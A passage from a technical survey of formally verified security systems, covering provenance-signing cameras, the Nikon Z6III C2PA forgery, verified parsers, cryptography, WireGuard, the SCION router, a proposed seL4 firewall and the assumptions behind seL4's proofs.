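Liu and colleagues acknowledge that someone could point their camera at a screen playing a fake video and obtain a valid signature. They leave the problem to future work, but suggest adding a depth camera, or a flash from which the device could estimate depth. Because a screen is flat, unlike a real street, this would make the attack harder by requiring a forger to get the depth right too. One could then prove that the depth readings were not those of a flat surface, but this would also be true of a scene staged by actors.

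The sensor turns light into numbers. Proofs about digital circuits start from those numbers, so they have to assume that the conversion works and that the sensor is the original one. A camera's owner who wants to fake a video could replace the sensor with a device that supplies false data. To prevent this, Liu and colleagues put the sensor, image processing, compression and signing in one sealed package. They assume, rather than prove, that nobody can physically tamper with the inside of the chip.

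For the step where software reads the sensor, a machine-checked design already exists. De Oliveira Nunes, Hwang and colleagues (2022), in *Privacy-from-Birth*, present VERSA, a small circuit that runs beside a processor and watches which memory addresses it uses. One of the rules they verified is:

Always: (something reads the sensor's memory) ∧ (the current instruction is outside the authorised program) ⟹ reset

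A trusted controller, such as a home gateway, authorises each run of a specific program with a single-use token. The program must run from first instruction to last without interruption. Any violation resets the chip and erases its working memory. The guarantee holds even if an attacker controls all the other software on the device, so it covers part of the privacy property. It does not cover mistakes in the authorised program, which could still send the data to the wrong person.

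VERSA adds only 255 logic elements to a processor that has 1,854, and checking the circuit took a little under four hours. But De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues built it for chips with about 64 kilobytes of addressable memory, and tried it with programs for devices such as a motion sensor and a thermometer. A single frame at 1280 × 720 pixels takes up 921,600 bytes even at one byte per pixel, about fourteen times as much as those chips can address. VERSA also resets the chip if other hardware accesses memory directly while the authorised program is running, and cameras usually move frames by direct access.

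The largest gap is in processing. ProvCam records 60 frames a second at this resolution, or about 55 million pixels a second. The processor in Parfait's signing device runs at 100 megahertz, so at that rate it would have fewer than two clock cycles per pixel. A verified camera would therefore need dedicated circuits for image processing and compression, and proofs about those circuits as well as the software.

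Compression is also hard to specify because it discards detail. F could include the exact compression algorithm, which would give a precise theorem that few people could read. The theorem could instead require that the compressed picture be close to the original, but a picture with a small average error across the whole frame could still show the wrong digit on a number plate.

ProvCam argues in prose, without a formal proof, that each of seven attacks would fail. One part of the design shows how much detail a proof would have to cover. Storing whole frames inside the small module would be expensive, so the module keeps them in the phone's ordinary memory, which an attacker may control. It computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of each frame when writing it to that memory and again when reading it back, and does not sign the video if the two differ. In an earlier version, stopping the recording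 at the wrong moment could leave part of an unchecked frame in the signed video. The designers noticed this and changed the module to count only complete frames. A proof of the signature property would have failed for the earlier version, because the signed video could contain data that never came from the sensor.

Other designs rely on TrustZone, a protected mode in ARM processors that isolates selected programs from the main operating system. *Minimum Viable Device Drivers for ARM TrustZone* (2021) describes a 50-line surveillance program that runs in this mode and stores pictures on a memory card. It takes 3.7 seconds per frame, most of it spent starting the camera. TrustZone reduces the amount of software that must be trusted, but Liu and colleagues point out that attackers have broken into it and the data still travels to the processor over wires that the owner can reach.

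Existing proofs cover the signing key better than any other part of the camera, because Parfait's device already protects one. At 1.1 signatures a second, the device could not sign every frame of a video, but ProvCam needs only one signature per recording because it links the hashes of the frames into a single final hash. The device signs whatever message the connected machine supplies, and the Parfait proof does not establish where that message came from.

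### Over the network to the viewer

*Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake* reports a verified Ethernet driver of 411 lines, compared with 351 for the C version. Another 391 lines describe the network card. The proof shows, among other things, that the driver accesses only the right addresses on the card and keeps sending and receiving separate. Proving that every packet is in Allowed would take a further theorem. The light bulb's proof is a precedent for such a theorem, since it restricts what a device does in response to any packet.

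seL4 could keep the camera's software apart from the program that controls the network, but only if engineers configure it correctly. The integrity theorem requires that isolated components have no write access to each other. The confidentiality theorem applies between groups of programs that the kernel schedules separately, not between any two programs, and neither theorem is available on every processor.

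In the last step, software on the viewer's computer checks the signature. Most work on this step follows the standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google and Microsoft. C2PA (2025) defines provenance as facts about the history of digital content. A camera or editing program attaches a signed record of these facts to the file. A valid signature shows that nobody has altered the record since it was signed with a particular key, but *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) notes that it does not certify that the record is true. Anyone can also remove the record, and C2PA does not protect against this.

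In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) present what they call the first formal-methods analysis of C2PA's core protocols. They found that an attacker can replace the timestamp without detection. The timestamp protects the signature, which protects the picture, but nothing in the signed data refers to the timestamp. They also changed the location in a photograph from Google's Pixel 10 Pro, which stores the location in a part of the file that the signature does not cover. An approved checking program displayed the false location without a warning.

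An unaltered picture from a pilot programme of Arizona's Secretary of State passed the check in January 2025 but failed it a year later. Golaszewski and colleagues advise against relying on C2PA for journalism or legal evidence yet. Version 2.3 of the standard included some of their suggestions, but they say that version 2.4, from April 2026, addressed none of their concerns. Even a camera with a perfect proof would depend on this software to get any information to viewers.

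### The Nikon Z6III

Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6III camera in firmware version 2.00. In early September 2025, Adam Horshack, who owned two Z6IIIs, found a way to make one of them sign a picture it had not taken. Videomaker's *Nikon announces temporary suspension of its Authenticity Service* describes the experiment. He photographed a graphic that read "Hacked by Horshack!" with the camera that had no signing function. He then moved the memory card to the other camera, chose the multiple-exposure mode, which can lay a new photograph over an existing one, and took the new photograph with the lens cap on. The black frame added nothing, so the result was the first camera's picture with the second camera's signature. It passed an online check run by the Content Authenticity Initiative.

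Horshack then wrote a program that converts any digital image into Nikon's raw format. With it he obtained a valid signature on an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). The program copied the picture exactly, so he didn't need to photograph a screen.

He did not have to steal the key, break the cryptography or replace the firmware. The manual itself tells users how to choose a raw file from the card as the first exposure, as PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) shows. The camera combined the two exposures as documented and signed the result. Suppose that Nikon had proved the following about its firmware, where x is the file on the card:

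(σ is a valid signature on p) ⟹ p = F(r) or p = Overlay(x, r)

The flaw would have remained even if the proof had been correct. The specification also has to say that x came from this camera's sensor and that nobody has changed it since. Anyone who tried to prove that stronger statement would have found the flaw, because the camera accepted any valid Z6III raw file on the card.

The same problem limits a more ambitious design. *Signing Right Away* (2025) proposes cameras whose signatures also carry evidence that the picture came from an authenticated sensor along a protected path and that certified firmware signed it. The paper argues that people checking a picture would then not need to trust the device's software. But such evidence identifies the firmware without showing that it is correct. Nikon's firmware was genuine, and a certified version with the same overlay function could also have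 signed the pug picture. The protected path would help only if the design also kept files on the memory card from entering it.

Nikon suspended the service on 5 September, which only stopped users from installing new certificates. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reported that the company would revoke every certificate it had issued. A certificate links a camera's key to its manufacturer, and revoking it is supposed to make checking programs stop trusting the key. According to Golaszewski and colleagues, the revocation came in November 2025, but months later Adobe's checking program still reported a signed AI image from the camera as valid. Another program reported it as invalid, and neither showed that the certificate had been revoked. The C2PA standard makes checking for revoked certificates optional, to protect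 users' privacy.

### Proofs about edited pictures

Newspapers crop photographs and blur faces, and any such change breaks a signature on the original. One solution uses zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a statement is true without revealing the secret data behind it. *ZK-IMG* (2022) applies them to pictures from signing cameras. The camera signs h, the hash of the original, and the editor publishes the new picture with a proof of this statement:

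there is an original such that Hash(original) = h and Edit(original) = the published picture

The reader can check the proof and the camera's signature without seeing the original, which may show a face the editor blurred. An editor can also publish only the hash of the edited picture and release the picture later. *ZK-IMG* gives the example of the photograph of President Obama in the White House situation room, taken during a military operation, when nobody could have published it.

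Proving time is the main practical obstacle. The editor's computer has to express both the edit and the hash as arithmetic on every pixel, and a 12-megapixel photograph contains 36 million colour values. Producing the proof therefore takes far more computation than making the edit.

A zero-knowledge proof covers one picture, whereas formal verification shows that a program is correct for every input it may receive. The software that creates and checks zero-knowledge proofs can have bugs, and someone could formally verify that software too. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a picture was only cropped, but not whether the crop misleads viewers, for example by removing the person who threw the first punch.

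*Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) extends the method to the C2PA record. Its first demonstration proves that a camera took a picture within a given distance of a public place, without revealing the exact coordinates. This can help a photographer protect a source, but the proof is reliable only if the camera signed the right location. If the location is outside the signed part of the file, as it is on the Pixel 10 Pro, an attacker can replace it with a false one and still produce a valid proof.

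### The closest attempts at a verified camera

A web search for cameras built on seL4, and a search of research papers for verified camera isolation and camera drivers, found no camera with an end-to-end proof. The searches were less thorough for CHERI, a processor extension that stops programs from using memory outside the bounds set for them, so a camera based on it may exist. The non-profit chip developer lowRISC offers boards with a CHERI version of Ibex, the processor adapted for Parfait, but does not present them as cameras.

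The closest candidate is a Google project, which *Announcing KataOS and Sparrow* (2022) described as a "provably secure platform" for small devices that run machine learning, with seL4 at its core. *CantripOS*, a later talk by Tate-Gans, Leffler and Yick, presented the project's operating system under a new name, with a test chip meant for low-power sensing. Google's published code for the chip includes a camera driver. But the team had copied the seL4 kernel in mid-2021 and changed how it allocates memory, and their slide on the kernel reads "Not verified (yet)". They listed the component that would manage sensors as future work.

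The 2022 announcement that called seL4 mathematically proven secure had already mentioned changes to the kernel. seL4's proofs apply to particular versions and configurations of its code, so a team that edits the kernel has to repair the proofs before it can claim the guarantee again. Even with an unchanged kernel, the camera driver, the image processing and the signing program would each need their own proofs. In *The seL4 verification project*, Trustworthy Systems, the group that first verified seL4, still describes verifying entire systems as its long-term goal.

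### Which property to prove first

Supporters of the proposal can reply that a narrow property is still worth proving. Isolation is the best candidate. Engineers could put a small verified device between an ordinary camera and the network that passes only packets in Allowed. Nobody would have to specify image processing or verify the camera's software, and the guarantee would hold even if an attacker took over the camera. The Little Bird, an autonomous helicopter, is a practical precedent. Its mission computer kept it flying safely with hostile camera software on board. But the isolation theorem would not protect the pictures. An attacker who controlled the recorder could watch everything, and the device would let forged video through.

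Another reply is that most break-ins to cameras exploit ordinary software flaws, so it matters little that a proof cannot cover the lens or the inside of the chip. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues write that attacks on connected devices are growing in scale and frequency, and that malware affects even simple ones. This makes the reply plausible, but does not show what share of camera break-ins begins with a software flaw. A proof of functional correctness would rule out a buffer overflow, but it would not stop an intruder from logging in with the factory password.

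If ordinary flaws are the main problem, there are also ways to address them that take less work than a proof. Google wrote almost all of its system in Rust, a programming language that prevents most memory errors, and CHERI catches many of them in hardware. Neither requires a specification of the whole program. A proof is worth the extra work only if it offers something more, such as a guarantee about every packet the camera can send.

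The reply about ordinary flaws is also weaker for signed pictures than for privacy or isolation. A burglar who wants to watch a house usually attacks its camera over the network, without touching it, but someone who wants a signature on a fake picture can buy the camera, open it, read the manual and try every function, as Horshack did with the Z6III.

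## Verified network components and what is missing for a whole network

*Provably Safe AI* proposes a secure communication network as its other demonstrator. A network has more parts than a camera, and they usually come from different makers. Suppose a control room sends a waterworks the command to close a valve. The software at each end has to read incoming messages without letting an attacker take control through a malformed one. The cryptography has to compute what its designers defined, and the protocol has to use it so that outsiders cannot forge the command. Routers and firewalls along the way have to forward the right packets and no others, following a configuration an administrator wrote. The computers at both ends also have to remain under their owners' control.

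### Reading messages and computing the cryptography

A parser is code that splits a message into its fields, which often include the message's length. If the length is given as 500 bytes but the message contains only 20, a parser that doesn't check the length also reads the next 480 bytes of memory. EverParse generates C parsers from a description of the message format, together with proofs about them. It comes from Project Everest, a collaboration led by Microsoft Research to verify the software behind secure web traffic.

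*Hardening Attack Surfaces with Formally Proven Binary Format Parsers* (Swamy et al., 2022) describes the use of verified parsers in Hyper-V, Microsoft's software for running several virtual machines on one computer. Developers wrote descriptions of nearly 100 message formats from four protocols and replaced handwritten parsers with ones generated from those descriptions. The proofs establish that a parser stays within its memory, that its arithmetic does not overflow, and that it accepts exactly the messages the description allows. They also establish that it never reads the same byte twice. Otherwise, a hostile virtual machine that shares memory with the parser could change a length from 20 to 500 between the parser's check and a second read. The proofs do not show that the description itself is correct, so a mistake in it would carry over into the parser.

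HACL*, the cryptography library that Parfait reuses, also comes from Everest. Its proofs cover memory safety, agreement with the mathematical definition of each algorithm, and secret independence, meaning that no branch or memory address depends on a secret. EverCrypt combines HACL* with verified assembly code and uses the fastest version that the processor supports. Firefox and the Linux kernel include code from HACL*, so cryptography has the best record of any part of a network for verified code in everyday use.

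Everest's researchers then worked on the protocols TLS and QUIC, which protect most web traffic. *Protocols to Code* (Pereira, Klenze and colleagues, 2025) notes that the versions written for verification run much more slowly than OpenSSL, the usual unverified library. Faster versions match the speed of optimised code in some cases, but each needs a further proof that it agrees with the slow one.

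### WireGuard

WireGuard is a protocol for virtual private networks. Two computers agree on fresh keys in a short exchange called a handshake, then encrypt everything they send each other. Researchers had already analysed the protocol by hand and with software tools, but they had not yet shown that a program people could run followed it.

*Sound Verification of Security Protocols* (2022) uses two tools to verify a Go implementation of WireGuard. Tamarin proves properties of a protocol model against a symbolic attacker, who can read, drop, replay and inject any message but cannot break the cryptography. The team generated an I/O specification for each side from the Tamarin model, listing the messages that side may send and when. Gobra, a verifier for Go, then checked the code against that specification. The 608 lines of verified Go cover the handshake and the encrypted traffic for both sides,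 and Gobra needs about two and a half minutes to check each side. The program works with the official version of WireGuard and can carry a computer's real traffic.

The team trusted the cryptographic and network functions that these 608 lines call, and did not verify the code that sets up keys and connections. They had also simplified the official program. *A Generic Methodology for the Modular Verification of Security Protocol Implementations* (2022) restored one feature, which lets the side that starts the connection send and receive at the same time, and verified the result. TCP throughput rose by a factor of 180, so the version verified earlier would have been too slow for most people. The second proof treats WireGuard's optional extra key, which the two sides share in advance, as known to the attacker. The results therefore do not depend on that key being secret, and they do not cover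 the protection it adds.

Both projects required people who understood program verification. With *AutoTam* (2026), a programmer writes the protocol in a special language, and the tool produces the Tamarin model. Its developers proved that properties that hold for all runs of the model also hold for the program. Their WireGuard implementation runs in their interpreter and works with existing implementations, at a speed they call acceptable.

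### Boxes that rewrite and filter packets

Home routers let many devices share one public address by rewriting the addresses in each packet, which requires a table of current connections. *A Formally Verified NAT* (Zaostrovnykh et al., 2017) proves that the C code of an address translator called VigNAT follows the published standard for this task, never crashes and never misuses memory. VigNAT handled about 10% fewer packets per second than an unverified translator built on the same packet library, and its delay was almost the same, at around 5 microseconds. It was several times faster than the translator in Linux.

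Its successor, Vigor, removed much of the manual work. A developer writes the program in C, keeps its tables in data structures the Vigor team has already verified, and writes the specification in Python. Vigor then proves automatically that the program meets the specification. The team verified an address translator, a load balancer, a bridge, a traffic limiter and a firewall, and extended the proofs through the packet library and network driver down to the hardware. They reported speeds competitive with unverified programs.

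Each of these theorems covers a single device. A firewall's specification defines which packets the firewall sends in response to those it receives, but it cannot rule out packets looping through the wider network. Pereira and colleagues set out to prove network-wide properties of this kind for a router already in use.

### The SCION router, from protocol model to running code

The internet consists of networks called autonomous systems, each belonging to one organisation, such as an internet provider. On the ordinary internet, each router decides where a packet goes next. In SCION, a redesign of the internet's architecture, the sender picks a path and writes it into the packet. More than 20 providers offer SCION, and Swiss banks use it to clear payments between themselves.

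A path consists of up to three segments, which run from the sender up to a core network, across the core, and down to the receiver. The autonomous systems on a segment authorise it in advance. Each adds a hop field that names the incoming and outgoing links and carries a message authentication code (MAC), a short tag that only someone with the secret key can compute:

σ = MAC_K(prev, next, β), and then β becomes σ ⊕ β

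K is the secret key of that autonomous system, prev and next are the two links, and β is an identifier that starts as a random number. The sign ⊕ (exclusive or) combines two numbers bit by bit, and applying it twice with the same number restores the original. Because every tag changes β, each tag depends on all earlier hops.

Suppose an attacker wants to place a hop through system Y before a hop through system X without the owners' authorisation. X's tag is valid only for a particular identifier β. The attacker can choose any tag s for Y and set the packet's initial identifier to s ⊕ β, so that the update yields β. But Y's router first recomputes its own tag, so s must equal MAC_K(prev, next, s ⊕ β), where K is Y's key. Without K, the attacker can only guess, and a guess at an n-bit tag succeeds with probability about 1 in 2^n.

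The team proved three properties of the network as a whole. Path authorisation means that packets travel only along authorised segments. Valley freedom means that a packet that has gone down from a provider to its customer never goes back up to a provider. Otherwise the customer, which pays both providers, would pay to carry strangers' traffic. Loop freedom means that no packet uses the same link twice. Each router checks only its own hop, so the hard part is showing that these local checks together guarantee the global properties.

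The proof begins in Isabelle with an abstract model that has no cryptography. The attacker can combine authorised segments in any way but cannot use others, so path authorisation holds by construction. Each packet also carries a record of the links it has actually used, which the attacker cannot alter. The team defined valley freedom and loop freedom as properties of this record and proved that every step of the model preserves them.

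A more concrete model adds the tags and a symbolic attacker who can read and inject packets anywhere and knows the secret keys of any autonomous systems he has compromised. Refinement requires every step of this model to match a permitted step of the abstract one, but a forged packet has no abstract counterpart. The team therefore cut each path at its first invalid hop, where a router would discard the packet anyway. They then worked through the nested tags to prove that the remaining path is authorised.

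The next model separates the routers from their surroundings and splits forwarding into receiving, processing and sending, as the real program does. Isabelle generates an I/O specification for the router from this model and a proof that the two agree. The team then translated the specification by hand into Gobra's notation. No proof covers this translation, which Pereira and colleagues describe as simple and mostly syntactic.

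Gobra connects the specification to the Go code through permissions. The program needs a single-use permission to send each packet. The specification grants this permission only for a packet in the output buffer, and a packet can enter that buffer only after the program has checked its links and its tag. If a programmer deleted the tag check, the program would never get the permission, and Gobra would reject the line that sends the packet. The team also proved that the router doesn't crash and that two threads never interfere with each other's data.

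These steps form a chain of the kind that connects a circuit to its specification:

Beh(network running the Go code) ⊆ Beh(routers and surroundings) ⊆ Beh(protocol with cryptography) ⊆ Beh(abstract protocol)

The three properties hold for every behaviour in the last set, so they also hold for every behaviour in the first. They hold for any network layout and any number of hops, which no test on a particular network could show.

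Another team had written the router for speed, without verification in mind. For instance, the code keeps a packet both as raw bytes and as structured fields that share the same memory, which most verifiers handle badly. Pereira and colleagues extended Gobra instead of rewriting the router, and made only three small changes to the code. The proof adds only comments, so the router runs as fast as before.

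| Part of the SCION work | Size | Effort | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol models and proofs in Isabelle | 16,100 lines, over 1,000 lemmas | 2 to 3 person-years | 5 minutes |
| Router code in Go | 4,700 lines, with 16,700 lines of annotations | About 2.7 person-years, without the work on Gobra | 46 minutes |

Verifying SCION exposed five weaknesses in the protocol and fourteen faults in the code, all of which SCION's developers fixed. The worst weakness was that routers did not limit the number of segments, so a sender could build any path by using a separate segment for every hop. Reviews and continuous testing had missed all fourteen faults in the code, one of which let an attacker craft a packet that a router kept sending back into its own network. The proof also led the team to propose another check in the protocol. Two compromised systems at the ends of a segment could previously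 create a loop through the honest systems between them, but with the new check an attacker needs to control every system on the path.

The comparison also led to a correction in the model. An early version checked packets as they left an autonomous system, whereas the code correctly checked them on entry.

The theorem is narrower than the claim in the title of *SCION is secure and provably so*, an account of the work by Anapaya, a company that sells SCION products. The theorem assumes that the control plane, the software that finds and authorises paths, is correct and secure, and that the compiler, operating system and hardware are correct. The team also wrote 2,600 lines describing how outside libraries behave but did not verify those libraries. SCION has about 35,000 lines of Go code, according to slides from one talk on the project, *verifiedSCION*, so the router is roughly an eighth of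 it. Another talk, *verifiedSCION* (Müller, 2024), listed two further goals: that the router eventually sends what it should, and that the code leaks nothing about its keys. Pereira and colleagues report neither property, although the I/O specification does limit what the router can put into a packet.

### A verified firewall for critical infrastructure

In 2025, David Dalrymple, first author of the paper on guaranteed safe AI, directed the Safeguarded AI programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British funding body. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), he called a formally verified firewall his "current leading hypothesis for a proof point". The firewall would secure point-to-point connections over the open internet. Power grids, water systems, radar and air traffic control used to have dedicated wires for such connections,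 but many now use the internet. He expected AI to make the proofs faster and cheaper to write.

The firewall was a hypothesis and may not be the programme's final choice. In May 2026 the programme's director, Nora Ammann, set out a revised plan in *Safeguarded AI*. The plan makes cybersecurity the first area of application but does not mention the firewall.

Neither document states a theorem. For a link between two gates, A in the control room and B at the waterworks, a reasonable one would be:

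(B passes message m to the waterworks) ⟹ (A accepted m from the control room earlier) ∧ (m ∈ Allowed) ∧ (B has not passed on m before)

The last condition stops an attacker from recording a genuine command and replaying it the next day. A second theorem would cover secrecy by stating that an outsider cannot distinguish two messages of the same length. Together, the two theorems describe a private network with a filter at each end, so WireGuard and Vigor's firewall are closer to Dalrymple's proposal than an ordinary office firewall is.

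The restriction to two ends makes the task easier. Peter Chubb, who works on seL4 at Trustworthy Systems, wrote on the project's mailing list that a two-port firewall is "*much* simpler, both to build and to analyse" than a switch, which must track the machines on every port and coordinate with other switches.

His group released a prototype firewall about two weeks before the interview appeared. It runs on LionsOS, an operating system for embedded devices. *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (Heiser, Velickovic and colleagues, 2025) describes LionsOS as based on seL4 and "designed with verification in mind". According to Trustworthy Systems' *TS News* (2025), the firewall routes traffic between two network interfaces and applies simple rules to three common protocols. It runs on a small commercial computer and in simulation. Each function is a separate program with its own memory, so seL4 can confine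 a fault to the program where it occurs.

So far, only the seL4 kernel underneath the firewall has been verified. A continuing project aims to extend that verification to all of LionsOS (Trustworthy Systems, 2025). The firewall also lacks features that an ordinary network needs, including IPv6, address translation and connection tracking (UNSW, *Deployable firewall based on seL4*). The group hoped to protect its own network with the firewall once students had added these features. In August 2026, the firewall was included as an example in LionsOS 0.4.0 (Trustworthy Systems, *TS News*, 2026).

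Trustworthy Systems' *Firewall based on LionsOS* describes a built-in web server through which an administrator can change the prototype's rules while the firewall is running. This would complicate a proof, because a theorem that every packet satisfies the current rules would remain true even if an intruder reached that server and allowed everything. The specification would therefore also have to define who may change the rules. For a fixed link between two sites, the designers could omit the web server and set the rules when they build the device.

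### Why the theorems do not add up

If someone built the valve link from the best available parts, two of the parts' theorems could be combined only if one guaranteed what the other assumed.

| Work | What the attacker can do | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| EverParse | Send any bytes, and change shared memory during parsing | Correct format description and compiler |
| HACL* | Choose inputs, and see which branches and addresses the code uses | Correct compiler, and instructions whose duration does not depend on secrets |
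| WireGuard in Go | Read, drop, replay and inject any message | Unbreakable cryptography; correct libraries, compiler and machine |
| Vigor | Send any packet | Correct compiler and hardware |
| SCION router | Read and inject messages anywhere, with the keys of some systems | Unbreakable cryptography; correct control plane, libraries, compiler and machine |
| seL4 | Run a hostile program on the same machine | Correct hardware, assembly code and boot code |

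HACL* seems well suited to supply the cryptographic functions that WireGuard's verified versions assume to be correct, but it would not complete their security proofs. HACL* is proved to compute the functions as defined, while the WireGuard proofs also require those functions to be unbreakable. In a symbolic model, two different messages never have the same tag, but with real n-bit tags some must, because there are more messages than tags. Everest's protocol proofs avoid this gap because they cover real cryptography and include the small chance of breaking it. For some symbolic models, researchers have proved that security against the symbolic attacker implies security against a real one. Pereira and colleagues point out that no such result is possible for most models that include exclusive or, including their own.

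The SCION proof assumes a correct operating system, and the verified seL4 kernel is not enough to meet that assumption. The router's Go code needs network connections and other services of a full operating system, which other programs must provide on a microkernel. Someone would have to write and verify that missing layer. LionsOS is largely intended to supply it, but nobody has yet verified all of LionsOS.

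All of the theorems in the table assume correct hardware, so five verified programs on the same chip are not independent defences, because a faulty processor would invalidate all of their theorems at once. The proofs also use different languages and tools, so an argument on paper would have to connect them, as in Parfait.

Network components that each meet their specifications can still fail to provide security when combined. Suppose a verified firewall at the waterworks admits only traffic from the address of the operator's workstation, but a verified address translator at the control room gives every machine in the building the same public address. The firewall then cannot distinguish the workstation from a visitor's laptop, so it admits traffic from both.

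Finding this mistake requires checking the configuration of the whole network. Tools for this turn the settings into a logical formula and use a solver to check whether any forbidden traffic can get through. Pereira and colleagues note that such tools examine a model of the network, not the code running on the devices. The tools mostly prove properties of single devices or one fixed network, and they don't account for attackers. An administrator has to run the check again after each change to the network. The check also needs a correct list of forbidden traffic, which only the people who run the waterworks can supply.

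Availability is harder to guarantee because an attacker can act on the physical line, which no program controls. One could prove that gate B passes on every valid command it receives, but an attacker can stop those commands from arriving by cutting the cable or flooding the line. The routing properties don't guarantee delivery either, since a router that discarded every packet would satisfy path authorisation, valley freedom and loop freedom. Pereira and colleagues exclude delivery from their work because it would require reserved bandwidth and protection against floods of traffic. The theorem proposed for the link also permits delay. An attacker could hold a valve-closing command for an hour before releasing it, unless the specification includes a time limit and the gates have trustworthy clocks. For air traffic control, losing the radar picture may be worse than letting someone else see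 it, and a verified firewall on the open internet cannot replace the availability that the dedicated wires offered.

The link does not protect against compromised endpoints. If malware on the operator's workstation sends the command to open a valve, gate A accepts it, encrypts it and delivers it with a valid tag. The theorem still holds, because the message did come from the control room. seL4 could keep the malware away from the program that issues commands, provided that program has no flaws. Gate B could refuse dangerous commands, such as one to open every valve at once. The definition of Allowed would then have to specify which combinations of commands are safe for the pipes and pumps. That requires a model of the waterworks as well as the network.

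## Verified systems under attack exercises and in service

Attack exercises and years of service test the whole system, including its unverified parts and the assumptions behind the proofs. Much of the published evidence concerns seL4, so this section starts with what its developers have proved.

### From a correct kernel to a secure one

In Isabelle, a proof writer can put "sorry" in place of a missing proof. The seL4 team removed the last "sorry" from its proof of functional correctness on 29 July 2009, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, an overview by one of the kernel's creators, writes that this first proof took 200,000 lines to cover 8,500 lines of C. The proofs have since grown to well over a million lines. In 2009 the team still had to assume the compiler was correct, as Klein (2009) acknowledged.

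A kernel can follow its specification exactly and still be insecure, if the specification lets one program overwrite another's memory. The developers therefore proved further theorems about the specification. These build on how seL4 controls access. A program can use an object, such as a page of memory or a communication channel, only through a capability, a record held by the kernel that refers to the object and lists what the program may do with it. From the capabilities in a system, the developers derive a policy that states which components may read from, write to or send messages to which others. They proved that no component ever gains more authority than the policy predicts, however long the system runs. Integrity then takes this form:

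(component c runs and changes the system's state from s to s′) ∧ (the policy does not let c modify x) ⟹ s′(x) = s(x)

The confidentiality theorem limits what information can reach a component. Suppose a drone has camera software, an encryption program and a radio. The policy may let information flow from the camera to the encryption program, and from there to the radio, but not directly from the camera to the radio. The theorem guarantees that any information about the pictures that reaches the radio came through the encryption program. This guarantee covers leaks through data that the kernel itself stores, but not leaks through timing.

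seL4 maintains availability through an unusual design in which the kernel never allocates memory on its own after start-up. A program must supply some of its own memory for the kernel to create a new thread, so a hostile program can use up only the memory it already has.

The proofs cover the kernel's C code, so they would guarantee little if GCC, an unverified compiler, mistranslated it. The team therefore built a tool that proves, for each compiled kernel, that the machine code means the same as the C code. Trustworthy Systems reports this result for 32-bit Arm and 64-bit RISC-V processors. The tool's proof depends partly on two automatic solvers, Z3 and SONOLAR, which the seL4 project considers less reliable than Isabelle.

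### Devices that bypass the kernel

The assumption about direct memory access is the most likely to cause problems for someone building a camera or a firewall. seL4 keeps programs apart with hardware that checks every address the processor uses. A network card or camera controller can often bypass this check by reading and writing memory without going through the processor, so a driver that gives it a wrong address could make it overwrite the kernel. The seL4 developers conclude that drivers for such devices "can and must be formally verified for the proof to carry over".

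Many designers rely on an IOMMU, hardware that limits which memory a device can reach. It gives real protection, but according to the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations*, the proofs don't cover it in any verified version of seL4.

A less obvious gap is that the proofs assume memory behaves normally when the kernel itself uses it, which is true only if the kernel meets certain conditions. The developers proved that it meets the conditions they listed. Isabelle cannot check whether the list is complete, and the developers acknowledge that this leaves room for human error.

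In July 2026, the developers fixed a fault in seL4's code for managing the processor's caches, which the proofs assume is correct. On 32-bit Arm, a program with enough permissions could map a page of memory, remove the table that made the page reachable, and then ask the kernel to clean the cache for that page. The kernel crashed because it did not check whether the page was still there. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) rates the fault as critical and states that it affected all earlier versions, including verified ones. Two common toolkits for building systems on seL4 do not give their components the permissions needed to trigger the crash. Four months earlier, Heiser had written that the verification rules out "kernel exceptions, crashes or other undefined behavior". His article lists the assumptions behind that claim, but without them the claim was wrong about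 the verified kernel.

### The versions covered in 2026

Each verified configuration of seL4 specifies the processor, the board and the optional features. In the table, hypervisor mode means that the kernel can run complete operating systems, such as Linux, in separate virtual machines.

| Processor | Hypervisor mode | Properties proved |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | No | Functional correctness, integrity, confidentiality, correct machine code, correct set-up of the programs on top |
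| 32-bit Arm | Yes | Functional correctness |
| 64-bit Arm | Yes | Functional correctness, integrity, confidentiality |
| 64-bit RISC-V | No | Functional correctness, integrity, confidentiality, correct machine code |
| 64-bit RISC-V, mixed-criticality version | No | Functional correctness |
| 64-bit x86 | No | Functional correctness, without the shortcut that speeds up messages |

Proofcraft, founded by the leaders of seL4's verification, completed two of these results in 2026. One is confidentiality on 64-bit Arm, announced in *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64*. The other is functional correctness for the mixed-criticality version, which lets safety-critical tasks share a processor with less important ones by limiting how much processor time each may use. In 2024, the seL4 Foundation presented slides listing 18 of 32 configurations as verified.

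Every proof in the table is for a single processor core. Heiser says work on a multi-core version is in progress. The x86 processors in most desktop computers and servers have the weakest coverage, with no security theorem and no hypervisor mode. The proofs therefore do not yet support a supplier's claim to use "the verified seL4 kernel" in a multi-core server.

### The HACMS vehicles before the rebuild

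In the 2010s, DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested whether verified software could withstand professional attackers. Its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme rebuilt the software of several vehicles. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) gives the programme managers' account, and *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (2018), by seL4's developers, adds the technical details.

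Under the threat model, attackers had complete knowledge of the design, including all source code, but no physical access to the vehicle. The managers focused on remote attacks because one attacker could use them against many vehicles at once. To limit the programme's scope, they also assumed that the hardware was correct.

HACMS used vehicles in pairs. Researchers developed their methods on an open design that everyone could study, and specialists then applied them to a proprietary vehicle. For aircraft, the open design was a hobbyist quadcopter and the proprietary vehicle was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, an autonomous helicopter large enough to carry two pilots. The ground vehicles included a US Army truck, which Andronick (2019) also describes as vulnerable before the rebuild.

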